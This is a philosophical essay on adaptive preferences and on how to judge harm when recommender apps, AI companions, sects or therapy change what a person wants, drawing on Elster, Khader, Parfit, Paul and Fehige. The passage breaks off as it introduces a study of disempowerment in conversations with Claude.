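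Sen's example is a good objection to hedonism, which has to count the woman's cheerfulness in full, and to any measure based on the share of her desires that are satisfied, because she can raise that share by giving up desires. It does less damage to a preference theory that ranks whole lives, because the theorist can ask whether she would rather be well fed. If she would, she is resigned rather than adapted, and she is badly off by her own preferences. Enoch mentions research, reported by the philosopher Peter Railton, on people with permanent colostomy bags. They are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients whose bags are temporary. Although their feelings have adapted, they would still prefer to live without a bag.

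The argument therefore depends on there being people who would turn down the better life if offered it, and the evidence on how common they are is mixed. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Adaptation could explain this, but the deprived teenagers might instead have wanted education as much as anyone and expected it to cost their families more. David Clark, reviewing work on developing countries, found only limited support for the claim that poor people's preferences adapt.

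Serene Khader thinks that Elster's definition misses many of the cases that worry people, and that the trouble lies in what a preference is *for*. In her account, which Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing;
- she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing;
- we do not think she would have formed it in good conditions.

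One of Enoch's examples, which goes back to reports by Khader, is a young woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Elster's definition may not cover her, since she may never have wanted anything else and so has no earlier desire to give up. Khader's definition easily covers her. It also explains why the case might be different for another woman Enoch imagines, who gives up her food out of pure love in a place where nobody expects it of her. This woman also prefers something bad for her, but her circumstances did not push her into it.

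Khader warns that outsiders often see adaptation where there is none. They may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman accepts less food because she would lose her place in her family if she refused, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. She recommends that aid workers talk with the people concerned before drawing conclusions about their preferences.

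This account poses a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge harm by preferences. Its first condition requires a standard of flourishing that does not depend on what the woman wants. With that standard, we can judge that hunger harms her without deciding whether her preference is adaptive. The account is also deliberately limited to *basic* flourishing. Leaving an amateur quartet hardly threatens that, so Khader's definition gives us no reason to discount Anna's later preferences.

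### In defence of adapted preferences

The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can identify the good ones by the person's own appraisal of them. On his view, if the would-be composer now prefers philosophy and is glad on reflection that she does, there is nothing to correct. This fits common sense, since people who could never adapt would spend their lives mourning careers and lovers they could not have had.

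Enoch agrees that adapting is often a very good idea, but he still finds something irrational in it. If someone offers you a fortune to want a saucer of mud, you have a reason to get yourself to want it, but the mud is no more desirable than before. Similarly, the pain of wanting a career in music is a reason to stop wanting it, but it doesn't make the career less attractive. Enoch calls these reasons of the wrong kind. His diagnosis assumes that things can be desirable independently of what people prefer. On a preference-satisfaction theory, there is no separate fact about the grapes that the fox's basic preference could get wrong. Enoch recognizes this difficulty and treats the plausibility of his diagnosis as a reason to reject such theories. That is a reasonable philosophical position, but it won't persuade anyone who already accepts them.

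Enoch also objects to relying on endorsement. The hungry woman may fully endorse her preference, with no rebellious wish at all. Her preference would pass Bruckner's test, but Enoch thinks her wholeheartedness shows how deeply oppression has shaped her. An influence can itself produce the endorsement, just as a nudge can lead people to approve of it.

Dismissing people's preferences as adaptive has met the most resistance in the case of disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be non-disabled, and sceptics reply that they have adapted. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reply assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute, and that the same reasoning would let a critic dismiss a gay man's contentment in a hostile society as mere adaptation to bad circumstances. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging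 the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports blanket claims that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

Jessica Begon thinks that some of this dispute comes from an ambiguity. Calling a preference adaptive may mean that it is a poor guide to what is best for the person, or only that it is a poor guide to what society owes her. The second claim doesn't require calling her irrational. A wheelchair user who doesn't want to enter the town hall may be right about her own interests, and the town may still owe her a ramp. Begon's distinction is useful for public policy, but it doesn't help us decide whether the missing ramp made her worse off, because a person can be denied what she is owed without losing anything she cares about.

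Dale Dorsey argues that a preference's being adaptive never explains what is wrong with it. One can test this by changing the cause of a preference while keeping the preference the same. If a blow to the head, rather than limited options, had made the hungry woman prefer hunger, her preference would trouble us just as much. The would-be composer's preference for philosophy is adaptive, yet it troubles hardly anyone. The difference seems to be that hunger is bad for people, while philosophy does little or no harm.

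Rosa Terlazzo argues that adaptive preferences can be bad for their holders but don't have to be, and that the same preference can be good for someone when judged from one time and bad when judged from another. After an experience that remakes a person's values, getting what she now wants may be better for her than getting what she would otherwise have wanted. Judged from her standpoint before the experience, though, some other change might have been better. Terlazzo thinks this is true on all the main theories of welfare. In Anna's case, it would mean accepting both the −6 and the +5, each as judged at its own date. This would leave open how good her year was as a whole, but it could still guide action. Before Anna installs the app, her friends have a reason to talk her out of it, but a year later they may have no reason to persuade her to return to her old preferences.

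### Tests based on how a preference was formed

Many writers would still like to discount the fox's preference because of where it came from. Elster thought it lacked autonomy. He could not find a definition of autonomy that satisfied him, so he treated autonomous desires as those that remain after removing the ones produced by sour grapes and a few similar mechanisms. Colburn points out that this is circular, because Elster faults adaptation for damaging autonomy but identifies autonomy by the absence of adaptation.

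Elster hinted at several places where the line might fall. He wrote that adaptation happens behind a person's back. Colburn observes that most of mental life does too, and nobody thinks hunger or sleepiness threatens autonomy just because we don't bring it on deliberately. Elster also wrote that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have, guide character planning. Colburn counters with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If she changes to fit her meta-preference, she will wash up willingly. But that meta-preference may itself be a product of her narrow options, and many people would say that the rebellious want was more truly hers.

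Colburn's own test is whether the influence was *covert*, meaning that it can explain the preference only while the person is unaware of that explanation. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If the manager tells them what he did, they will either find other reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the craving. In both cases the advertisement is no longer the whole explanation. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only ground for believing it is that they are out of reach. Character planning is not covert, because the planner knows what she is doing.

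Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn never shows what is wrong with a preference formed through covert influence. This is a serious objection if we are asking about welfare. Suppose a nervous child comes to love the piano because her teacher praised her far more than she deserved. The influence was covert, since the praise worked only because she did not see through it, but the piano may have given her fifty years of pleasure.

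Enoch instead suggests that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's rights shaped it. The fox in the fable passes this test because nobody wronged him. But suppose the grapes were his and within easy reach, and someone took them away. If the fox then stops wanting them, his new preference is not fully his own. Neither is the hungry woman's, however warmly she endorses it. The injustice must shape the preference in the right way, though. Enoch imagines a captive who, over several years, comes to love playing a piano that her kidnapper happened to leave in the room. Her taste for the piano is her own. Autonomy also comes in degrees on this view, depending on how grave the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference.

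Enoch's test has one advantage over Khader's account, which is that we can use it to criticize even a preference for something good. If we used unjust means to give someone better tastes, Enoch would still count her autonomy as damaged. The same feature makes the test a poor measure of harm. Aesop's theft wronged one fox and not the other, but both go without the same grapes and have stopped wanting them, so the theft doesn't make the first fox's loss any bigger.

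Enoch could answer that it affects welfare in another way. He holds that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, a better life, so satisfying an injured preference adds less to it. This view of welfare is respectable, but it is no longer a preference-satisfaction theory, because autonomy now counts whether or not the person wants it. Much of the preference criterion's appeal was that it let each person's own wants settle such matters.

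Knowing which preferences to distrust also does not tell us what to use in their place. Suppose we decide that Anna's later preferences are not autonomous. If we give no weight to satisfying them, her evening of videos scores 0, compared with the 10 she would have had from the cello, so the harm is 10. If we use her earlier preferences instead, the harm is 6, as before. The history of her preferences gives us no reason to choose one method over the other. The hungry woman may have no earlier preference to go back to, since she grew up with the one she has.

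### Two cases of sour grapes with AI

Ravi likes radio plays, and his audio app used to recommend several a week. He plays short comedy clips more often, so the app gradually stops recommending the plays. For a month he watches for them and is disappointed. He assumes nobody makes them any more. After a year he has stopped thinking about them, and when a friend mentions one, he says he always found them slow.

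Ravi's case is closer to the fable than Anna's is, because the option disappeared before his taste changed. Tests based on how a preference formed give different results here. By Elster's standard, his preference is suspect because he never noticed the process. It may pass Colburn's test, since he could learn what the recommender did, not mind, and go on finding plays slow. By Enoch's test, the result depends on what the company owed him. If it had promised to show him everything from the producers he follows, it wronged him by hiding the plays. If it had promised nothing, he was just unlucky in his app, and his new taste is as much his own as the old one. He could also have searched for the plays, so they had become harder to find but not impossible to get.

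We can score the stages separately to see whether the harm lies in the lost option or in the changed taste. Suppose Ravi's numbers match Anna's, with plays in place of the cello and clips in place of videos, and that the app brings the plays back in the end.

| Stage | What he listens to | Earlier preferences | Later preferences | Own-time standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on offer, old taste | Plays | 10 | 3 | 10 |
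| Plays gone, old taste | Clips | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Plays gone, new taste | Clips | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Plays back, new taste | Clips | 4 | 8 | 8 |

By his earlier preferences, the whole loss of 6 comes when the plays disappear. The change of taste adds nothing to it while they are gone, since he would be listening to clips anyway. It starts to matter when they return, because with his old taste he would go back to them and score 10, whereas now he ignores them and stays at 4. By the own-time standard, the change of taste even helps him at first, raising his evenings from 4 to 8, but it leaves him 2 worse off each evening once the plays are back. (This column again assumes that we can compare how strongly he wants things at different times.) The oddest result comes from the later preferences, by which the disappearance of the plays is a gain of 5 from the first evening, when Ravi was still looking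 for them.

So losing the option harms Ravi while the plays are missing, and his changed taste can make the harm permanent. Dorsey's doubt seems right about the period when the plays are missing, because the loss is the same whether Ravi has adapted or is merely resigned. It seems less convincing afterwards, because Ravi would have pressed play if he had merely been resigned.

The distinction matters more when different parties are responsible for the two changes. Joan has moved to a new town, works from home and knows nobody. She starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings, and after a year she says that people are selfish and tiring and that she is better off without them. Before calling this sour grapes, we would need to rule out three other explanations. She may be resigned, in which case she would drop the companion for a real friend if she could. She may have learned from experience,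 if she has had plenty of friends and likes this better. Or she may have picked up a false belief about how selfish people are, in which case we can still judge her year by her old wish for good company. Her basic preference has changed only if she would now turn down company she knew to be kind and easy to find.

Suppose Joan came to prefer evenings with an AI companion because she had no friends to see. The company that makes the companion did not cause her loneliness, so if the harm lies in the lost option, the companion did not cause it. By Joan's earlier preferences, the companion may well have helped. Suppose those preferences valued an evening with friends at 10, an evening with the companion at 4, and an evening alone at 1. While she has no one to see, the companion makes her 3 better off each night. Then a neighbour begins to invite her round. She would have gone if she didn't have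 the companion, but now she stays in, which leaves her 6 worse off each time. Two hundred lonely evenings with the companion add up to a gain of 600, which a hundred refused invitations would cancel.

On these numbers, whether the companion harmed Joan depends on how soon the invitations would have come, how long she goes on refusing them, and whether the companion helped keep them away. If she would have joined a choir out of boredom in her third month, the companion took away the option as well as her desire for it, and most of those two hundred evenings should not count in its favour.

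## Judging by the preferences held before the influence

The sums about Joan's evenings used the preferences she had before she met her companion. This is appealing because the company behind the companion did not shape those preferences. An evening with the companion still scores 4 however fond of it Joan becomes, so nobody can improve the verdict by changing her tastes. Designers who train an AI system on its user's initial preferences rely on the same protection.

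The standard also explains why successful brainwashing is horrible. Imagine that a sect abducts a doctor who loves her family and her work. After two years of isolation and drugs, she scrubs the sect's floors, wants nothing else, and would turn down a rescue. Her contentment would not reassure most people. If anything, it makes the story worse because, judged by her earlier preferences, she has lost nearly everything she wanted from life and no longer wants it back.

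*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives a more pleasant example of the same issue. A man has a happy and fulfilling life ahead of him, but taking a certain pill would make him even better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including overall preference satisfaction. Suppose the pill works by replacing the people and projects he cares about with others that will go better. Many of us would sympathize if he refused it. Judging by the preferences he has before taking the pill supports his refusal, since the extra satisfaction would come from things he doesn't want.

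### Education, therapy, recovery and conversion

This protection has a price. Take an influence that changes only a person's basic preferences and leaves her options, information and self-control as they were. Without it, she would choose the option *a* that her earlier preferences rank highest. With it, she chooses some option *b*. If U is her earlier utility function, then

U(b) − U(a) ≤ 0,

because no option scores higher than *a* on U. Anna's −6 is one instance. Unless the person has a preference about the change itself, the earlier standard can never count a pure change of basic preferences as a benefit, whether the cause is a sect or a good school.

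Most real influences also change options, information or self-control, so the standard is less strict in practice than the inequality suggests. Recovery from addiction often meets it easily. Sunstein's smoker Ted, for example, already wished he could stop. But if a man likes heroin, doesn't want to give it up, and enters a clinic only because his family tricks him, then by his earlier preferences they have harmed him, even if he is grateful for the next thirty years.

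Therapy, too, can serve the wants a person already has or change them. Most patients arrive with a complaint and want relief from it. But a lawyer might ask for help in coping with eighty-hour weeks, so that his firm will make him a partner, and come out no longer caring about the partnership. Judged by the preferences he brought to the first session, he has lost his career because of the therapy. Schools give children skills that serve wants they already have, but they also try to instil new ones, such as Hayek's taste for Trollope. Universities sometimes advertise this aim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that their mission statements appear to strive to transform students.

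The same entry discusses Saul, who in the New Testament persecutes Christians until he is converted on the road to Damascus and becomes the Apostle Paul. By his earlier preferences, an apostle's life was about as bad as any he could have had. A defender of the standard who thinks Saul's new belief was true could reply that he only corrected a false belief about God, and that his basic wish to serve God never changed. An atheist can't give that reply, and would have to say that the conversion was bad for Saul or find some other standard.

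One can also accept these verdicts but soften them, because welfare is not the only thing that matters. Perhaps Saul became a better man but ended up worse off. This is much more plausible for an apostle who suffered for his faith than for the lawyer who now gets home for dinner.

### Earlier preferences that came from an earlier influence

The preferences a person held before one influence may have been shaped by earlier influences. Suppose that after her year of videos Anna installs a second app, which makes her love the cello again and sends her back to the quartet. Just before installing it, she rated the cello 3 and videos 8, so by those preferences the second app leaves her 5 worse off each evening. The first app left her 6 worse off by the preferences she held before it. By this standard each app harmed her, even though together they returned her to where she started.

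This result is harder to accept in the case of the abducted doctor. Suppose her sister finds her and patiently talks her into caring about her children again. The preferences she held just before her sister's influence are the ones the sect gave her, and judged by those, the rescue harms her. We could use the preferences she had before the sect instead, but we would then be choosing them because we think the sect's influence was illegitimate or the older preferences were more truly hers, not simply because they came first. We would need an argument for that.

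Gradual change makes it hard to choose which date's preferences to judge by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that in love, no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, yet two people may look back after decades and find that they have come to want quite different things. We may never find much loss if we judge each step by the preferences of the day before, but we may find a great deal if we judge the whole change by the preferences of the first day. For Anna, the day she installed the app is a natural starting point, but someone who has used recommenders since she was eight has no adult preferences from before she used them.

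### Parfit on past desires

Even a well-formed earlier preference may seem to lose its authority once the person no longer has it. Parfit (1984) gives an example from his own life in *Reasons and Persons*. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count, seventeen years of wanting to be a poet should still have given him a strong reason to write poems, but Parfit thinks most of us would find that hard to believe.

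He also imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it, until a new passion makes him indifferent to the city. He has only a few years left to live. If we count desires by strength and duration, his desires from those fifty years may outweigh everything he will want from now on. It would then be worse for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to continue and never will again.

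Parfit was asking what a person has reason to do now, not whether something harmed him. One could agree that Anna has no reason to go back to the cello and still think that the app made her life worse. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues directly about welfare. At 21, Gary longs to live in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, and at 30 his employer posts him there for two years. Choo finds it intuitive that living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary, and supports this with two principles. Nothing can benefit a person at a time when he does not want it, since a benefit must not leave him indifferent, and nothing can benefit him before all the conditions for the benefit are in place. Gary is not yet living in Japan at 21 and no longer wants to by 30, so there is no time at which he could benefit.

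If Choo is right, the earlier standard is hard to defend. In the life without the app, Anna's evenings at the cello would have benefited her because she would have gone on wanting them. In the life with the app, she benefits to the extent that she gets what she wants in that life. Comparing the two lives this way is the own-time standard, and it gives her earlier preferences no role in judging her present evenings.

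The argument is not conclusive. Choo reports that not everyone shares his intuition, and Bruckner rejects it in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*. On Bruckner's view, satisfying a desire that someone no longer holds does her good, but the good belongs to the past, when she held it. The app would then have made Anna's life worse during the time before she installed it, which is a strange time for the harm to occur. Someone might instead ask how Anna would regard her evenings of video if she had never changed. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, thinks that prudence should ignore the attitudes a person would have had towards a life if she had lived a different one.

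Parfit does think that someone can rationally ignore a past desire if he gave it up because he now rejects the value judgment behind it. But when a man dies, his wishes become past without any change of mind. The doctor in the sect is in some ways closer to the dead man, since she did not reconsider medicine and find it worthless. *Remaining True to Ourselves* develops a similar idea for people with dementia. A person's current values normally have authority because they are the latest revision of his earlier ones. But if he can no longer comprehend his former values, he has not revised them, and they still help to define his interests where they remain relevant to his life.

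This is a promising way to limit the earlier standard. It would keep the verdict on the sect if the doctor can no longer understand what she saw in her old life, and it would drop the verdict on most education. Its verdict on Anna is less clear. She remembers why she loved the quartet, but she stopped caring about it without ever reconsidering it, as Parfit did with his poems.

### Conditional and unconditional desires

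Some desires are conditional on our still having them when the time comes. In Parfit's example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. If the desire fades, staying on the shore doesn't frustrate it. Parfit thinks many desires are like this, particularly those we have because we expect to enjoy getting what we want. His own desires to be a poet and for Venice to survive were unconditional.

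The distinction removes many of the standard's silliest conclusions. A boy who wants to spend his adult Saturdays on model trains presumably wants this only if he still likes trains, so the teacher who gets him interested in chemistry has not harmed him. Likewise, if Anna wanted to keep playing only as long as she enjoyed it, her −6 disappears. But the standard still can't count either change as a benefit.

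*Past Desires and Well-being*, a recorded University of Oxford presentation, attributes to the philosopher H. E. Baber the view that fulfilling a person's unconditional desires still contributes to her welfare after she has lost them, and argues that desire theorists have to reject it. The poet example supports that argument, but another of Choo's examples seems to support Baber's view. A man who loves his wife wants to take care of her when he is old, whether or not he wants to by then. If something makes him indifferent to her, his indifference does not obviously settle whether he has lost anything. Choo would apply the same rule to him as to Gary.

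Conditional desires raise a more serious difficulty. If Anna's wish to play the cello lapses as soon as she stops having it, an app can avoid frustrating the wish by destroying it. The condition therefore permits the self-confirming influence that the standard was meant to rule out. Anna could answer that she never meant to include every way of losing interest. She wanted to keep playing unless she grew tired of it in the ordinary course of things, which doesn't include losing interest because of a program tuned to hold her attention. This answer is sensible, but it makes the judgment depend on her preferences about how she may change rather than on her preference for the cello.

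### Transformative experience

L. A. Paul's work raises a different doubt, about whether the earlier self knew enough to judge. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary has read everything about colour but does not know what it is like to see red, or whether seeing it will delight or frighten her.

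Paul thinks that people deciding whether to have a first child are in Mary's position. To choose rationally, they have to estimate the value of each outcome. If they choose by what it would be like to be a parent, they can't make this estimate, because they can't know what it would be like. They may guess a value correctly, but they have no grounds for the guess. Cautious rules for deciding under ignorance, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help, because they also require values for the outcomes. The experience may be personally transformative too, like the adoption in Pettigrew's example.

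Joan's score of 4 for an evening with an AI companion seems unreliable in this light, if she set it before she had ever talked to one. If she was mistaken about what such evenings are like, she would find out only by spending months of them with a companion, and those months may also change her basic preferences. We might then never learn what score the earlier Joan would have given had she known what the evenings were like.

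Asking people who have already changed may not solve the problem. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian (2017), Paul imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and recommend it. Their testimony is suspect because they now have vampires' preferences. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), an interview with Paul, extends the question to social media, where people must decide whether to go by their current preferences or those they would have as users.

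Critics think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling knows a good deal about parenthood, and Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can use experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than about familiar ones. This is good evidence against treating transformative choices as a special case, although people could still be rather bad at forecasting both.

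Other critics object that people often care about more than what a life feels like. The doctor could want not to abandon her children without knowing how it feels to be a contented floor-scrubber. Villiger defends Paul by arguing that an experience nobody can assess beforehand might always prove good or bad enough to outweigh the rest. That may be a fair point about how to choose. When judging harm, though, the doctor's preference not to leave her children was well grounded however her new life would feel, whereas Anna's low opinion of video evenings depended heavily on how she expected them to feel.

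### Advance consent and self-binding

A person who cannot foresee her later preferences can still have views about how they may change. Anna might be happy for her tastes to shift because she hears more music, but object if they shift because a program has learned what keeps her watching. The earlier standard becomes much more plausible if we judge influences by meta-preferences like these. Some pure changes in basic preferences can then be acceptable under it, because the inequality above rests on the assumption that the person does not care about the change itself. For example, a student who enrols to acquire better taste gets the change she wanted, whereas the doctor did not authorize any change.

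A person can also give this kind of consent without knowing what the experience will be like. Paul's solution to her puzzle is that someone may reasonably choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, whether it turns out well or badly. Villiger reports that this solution won little support, partly because it does not help anyone choose between two transformative options. But it does describe a preference that a person can have before the experience.

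She may also forbid a change. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's case of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit thinks that if the man is convinced those later values are worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them equal weight now. If he expected to grow wiser, he should give them more. But in twenty years he will be able to reason the same way about the values of his youth.

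Ulysses is the classic example of self-binding. He wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be untied. They were right to ignore him. Parfit's explanation is that extraordinary temptation clouds judgment, as addiction does in a smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The crew's refusal is also easier to justify because the temptation passes. Once the ship is out of earshot, Ulysses is glad they kept him tied up, so his preferences before and after the song agree.

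The hard case is a later self who calmly keeps objecting. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and says he releases her from her promise.

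Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can think she is still bound by her promise only if she believes that the man now asking her to break it is, in some sense, not the man she made it to. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural and treats it as partly a truth about whom she loves.

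Her loyalty is understandable, but it does not show that keeping the promise is good for her husband. If the middle-aged man is a different self, she is making him poorer for the sake of somebody else. If he is the same person, he should have a say in his own life. Either way, the young man's authority to bind him does not settle whether being bound is good for him.

Consent has the same limit. If Anna had signed a form accepting whatever the app did to her tastes, the form might defeat a complaint that the app's makers wronged her. But it wouldn't mean she had lost nothing, just as a gambler who agrees to a bet can still lose money. Suppose she had instead asked the viola player to delete the app after a year, whatever she said by then. When the year is up, she has been away from her phone for two weeks, and she calmly tells him she has changed her mind. If he deletes it anyway and she drifts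 back to the quartet with her new tastes intact, he has done what she asked a year ago, but she gets evenings that are a 3 for her instead of an 8.

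## Judging by the preferences held after the influence

When the viola player deletes the app, he acts on wishes Anna no longer has, and she is the one who has to fill her evenings afterwards. That is the simplest reason to judge the app by her later preferences. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, measuring hers by wants she has lost seems as odd as choosing her dinner by what she liked when she was nine.

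She also knows more than she did. Before the app changed her habits, she had only watched a few clips before bed, so her score of 4 for a whole evening of videos was partly a guess. Her score of 8 is based on months of such evenings. She still remembers the quartet, so she can compare the two from experience. If an experience is transformative in L. A. Paul's sense, only someone who has had it can make that comparison. Some of the rise from 4 to 8 may be because she corrected a bad forecast, rather than because she now cares about different things.

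Judging by later preferences also works in some of the cases that cause problems for the earlier standard. The heroin user whose family tricked him into a clinic is still grateful thirty years later, and the lawyer is glad to be home for dinner. The later person can also complain if the influence has left them worse off. If the app had left Anna as fond of the quartet as ever but unable to put down her phone, she would be worse off by her later preferences and could tell us so.

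### Influence that produces its own approval

The trouble starts when the influence changes what she would complain about. Take again an influence that changes only a person's basic preferences, so that she chooses *b* instead of *a*. If V is her later utility function, then

V(b) − V(a) ≥ 0,

because no option scores higher than *b* on V. Anna's +5 is one instance. This is the mirror image of the earlier standard's problem: unless the person has a preference about the change itself, the later standard can never count a pure change of basic preferences as a harm. By the later standard, then, the sect that abducted the doctor did her good, provided the brainwashing worked. If it had half worked and left her missing her children, the same standard would condemn it.

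One can accept this and still condemn the sect for wronging the doctor and hurting her family. But most people who hear the story also pity the doctor, which suggests they think she has lost something herself. A defender of the view could also count her approval only if it lasts after she has tried the alternatives, such as a month at home with her children. This would deal with a sect that relied on isolation and drugs, but not with one whose effects were permanent.

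The later standard also cannot rely on someone never regretting what happened. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If the absence of regret showed that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is the same contradiction that arises with Mary's health plans.

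Parfit's solution is to compare the strength of the preferences he would have had in each alternative. If he would have been only mildly glad to have gone to the party, but is very glad to have read *King Lear*, then reading gave him the better evening. This is the own-time standard, under which a life can be worse than an alternative even if the person living it is glad throughout. It gives −2 for Anna, who is glad of her videos but would have been gladder of the cello.

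### Stronger cravings and Parfit's addict

If we compare the strengths of preferences, anyone who can increase a craving can change the result. Suppose the app keeps strengthening Anna's craving until an evening of videos is worth 12 to her instead of 8, and nothing else changes. The clips are no better, the cello still scores 3 by her later preferences, and without the app her evenings would still have been worth 10 to her.

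| | Videos worth 8 to her | Videos worth 12 to her |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Later preferences | 8 − 3 = +5 | 12 − 3 = +9 |
| Own-time standard | 8 − 10 = −2 | 12 − 10 = +2 |

Multiplying her later scores by 1.5 also turned −2 into +2, but that only changed the units. Here the units stay the same and Anna actually wants videos more. The own-time standard therefore counts the app as harmful if it makes her fairly keen on videos, but as beneficial if it makes her desperate for them.

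Parfit's addict is the extreme case. She wakes every morning with a strong desire to inject a drug, and she has an endless supply of it. She didn't want to become an addict and will always regret it, but only mildly. Suppose the regret counts for −3 a day and the satisfied craving for +9. A *summative* theory, Parfit's term for one that adds up all her desires, implies that the drug makes her better off by 6 every day. Parfit finds this implausible, and he is surely right that one needn't be a hedonist to agree.

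Parfit shows that we would go too far if we fixed this problem by ignoring every desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in great pain wants very much for it to stop, and she would rather not have that desire, since without it she would not be in pain. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that her pain isn't bad for her.

Parfit counts only preferences about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole, which he calls *global*. The addict prefers not to be addicted, both before her first dose and after it, so the drug makes her life worse however many cravings she satisfies. Parfit's approach gives this result because the drug doesn't change how she views her life. But Anna's app changed her view of her life, so she says she prefers her evenings as they are and may well say the same about her life as a whole. If a drug also made the addict glad to be addicted,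 being addicted would satisfy her later global preferences.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes merely behavioural desire, a disposition to try to get something, from genuine attraction to it. If only genuine attraction matters for welfare, then satisfying a craving that drives the addict to the syringe without making the injection appeal to her adds nothing to her welfare. In Anna's case, we would need to ask whether she looks forward to her evenings or just picks up her phone automatically. But if the app has made videos genuinely attractive to her, her later preferences count in full and the circularity returns.

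### Fehige on creating a desire and satisfying it

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige took a more radical view in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), arguing that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". On this view, which he called *antifrustrationism*, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having it, other things being equal. Frustrated preferences make things worse, and satisfying a preference only prevents that.

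This view handles the addict's case well. The satisfied morning cravings add nothing in the drug's favor, and the frustrated wish not to be an addict counts against it. The view also removes the reward for creating stronger cravings. With the app, Anna wants videos and gets them, and without it she would have wanted the cello and got that. Neither life contains a frustrated preference about her evenings, so the difference between the two lives is 0 whether videos are worth 8 to her or 12.

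But 0 isn't a harm either. If we count only the preferences held in each life at the time, a sect that removes all of the doctor's old wants hasn't affected her welfare. Fehige's view also treats getting rid of a frustrated want as no worse than satisfying it. On this view, Ravi's app harms him while he is still looking for his radio plays, and the harm ends when he stops caring about them, just as it would have ended if the plays had come back. A Stoic might accept that, but it means that giving up a want because you can't satisfy it leaves you as well off as satisfying it.

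Fehige's view also has the hard-to-accept implication that, in Hayek's example, a school that gives a child a taste for Jane Austen and a library in which to indulge it does her no good by satisfying that taste. And if satisfying a preference never makes a life better, a long and happy life with one small unfulfilled wish is worse than never having lived, which very few people believe. Fehige has a strong case that satisfying a want isn't automatically a benefit when the same party created it, but his explanation, that satisfying a want is never a benefit, is much harder to accept.

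### Approval and regret as evidence

Someone who rejects the later standard might still use later approval as evidence. A hedonist, for example, can treat the fact that Anna is pleased with the app as a sign that she enjoys her evenings. But this sign is weak if the app also pleases most of the people it harms, and regret may then be better evidence.

Suppose an app has, by some independent measure, helped half its users and harmed the other half. Of those it helped, 90 per cent are pleased with it and 10 per cent regret using it. Of those it harmed, 70 per cent are pleased and 30 per cent regret it. The odds are then only 9 to 7 that the app helped a user who is pleased, but 3 to 1 that it harmed a user who regrets using it. Regret is the better evidence here because the app tends to make people approve of it, so those who regret using it came to that view despite its influence.

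Regret can mislead as well. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of emerging adults who have AI partners, describes users who became increasingly invested in the relationship while feeling ashamed, because they thought others looked down on it. Their shame may reflect other people's attitudes more than any fault in the relationship. People also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. And someone may feel no regret because the influence has removed whatever would have made her regret it, as with the doctor.

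### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

In January 2026, researchers published a large study of how people use Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
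- her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or
- her actions are misaligned with her values.

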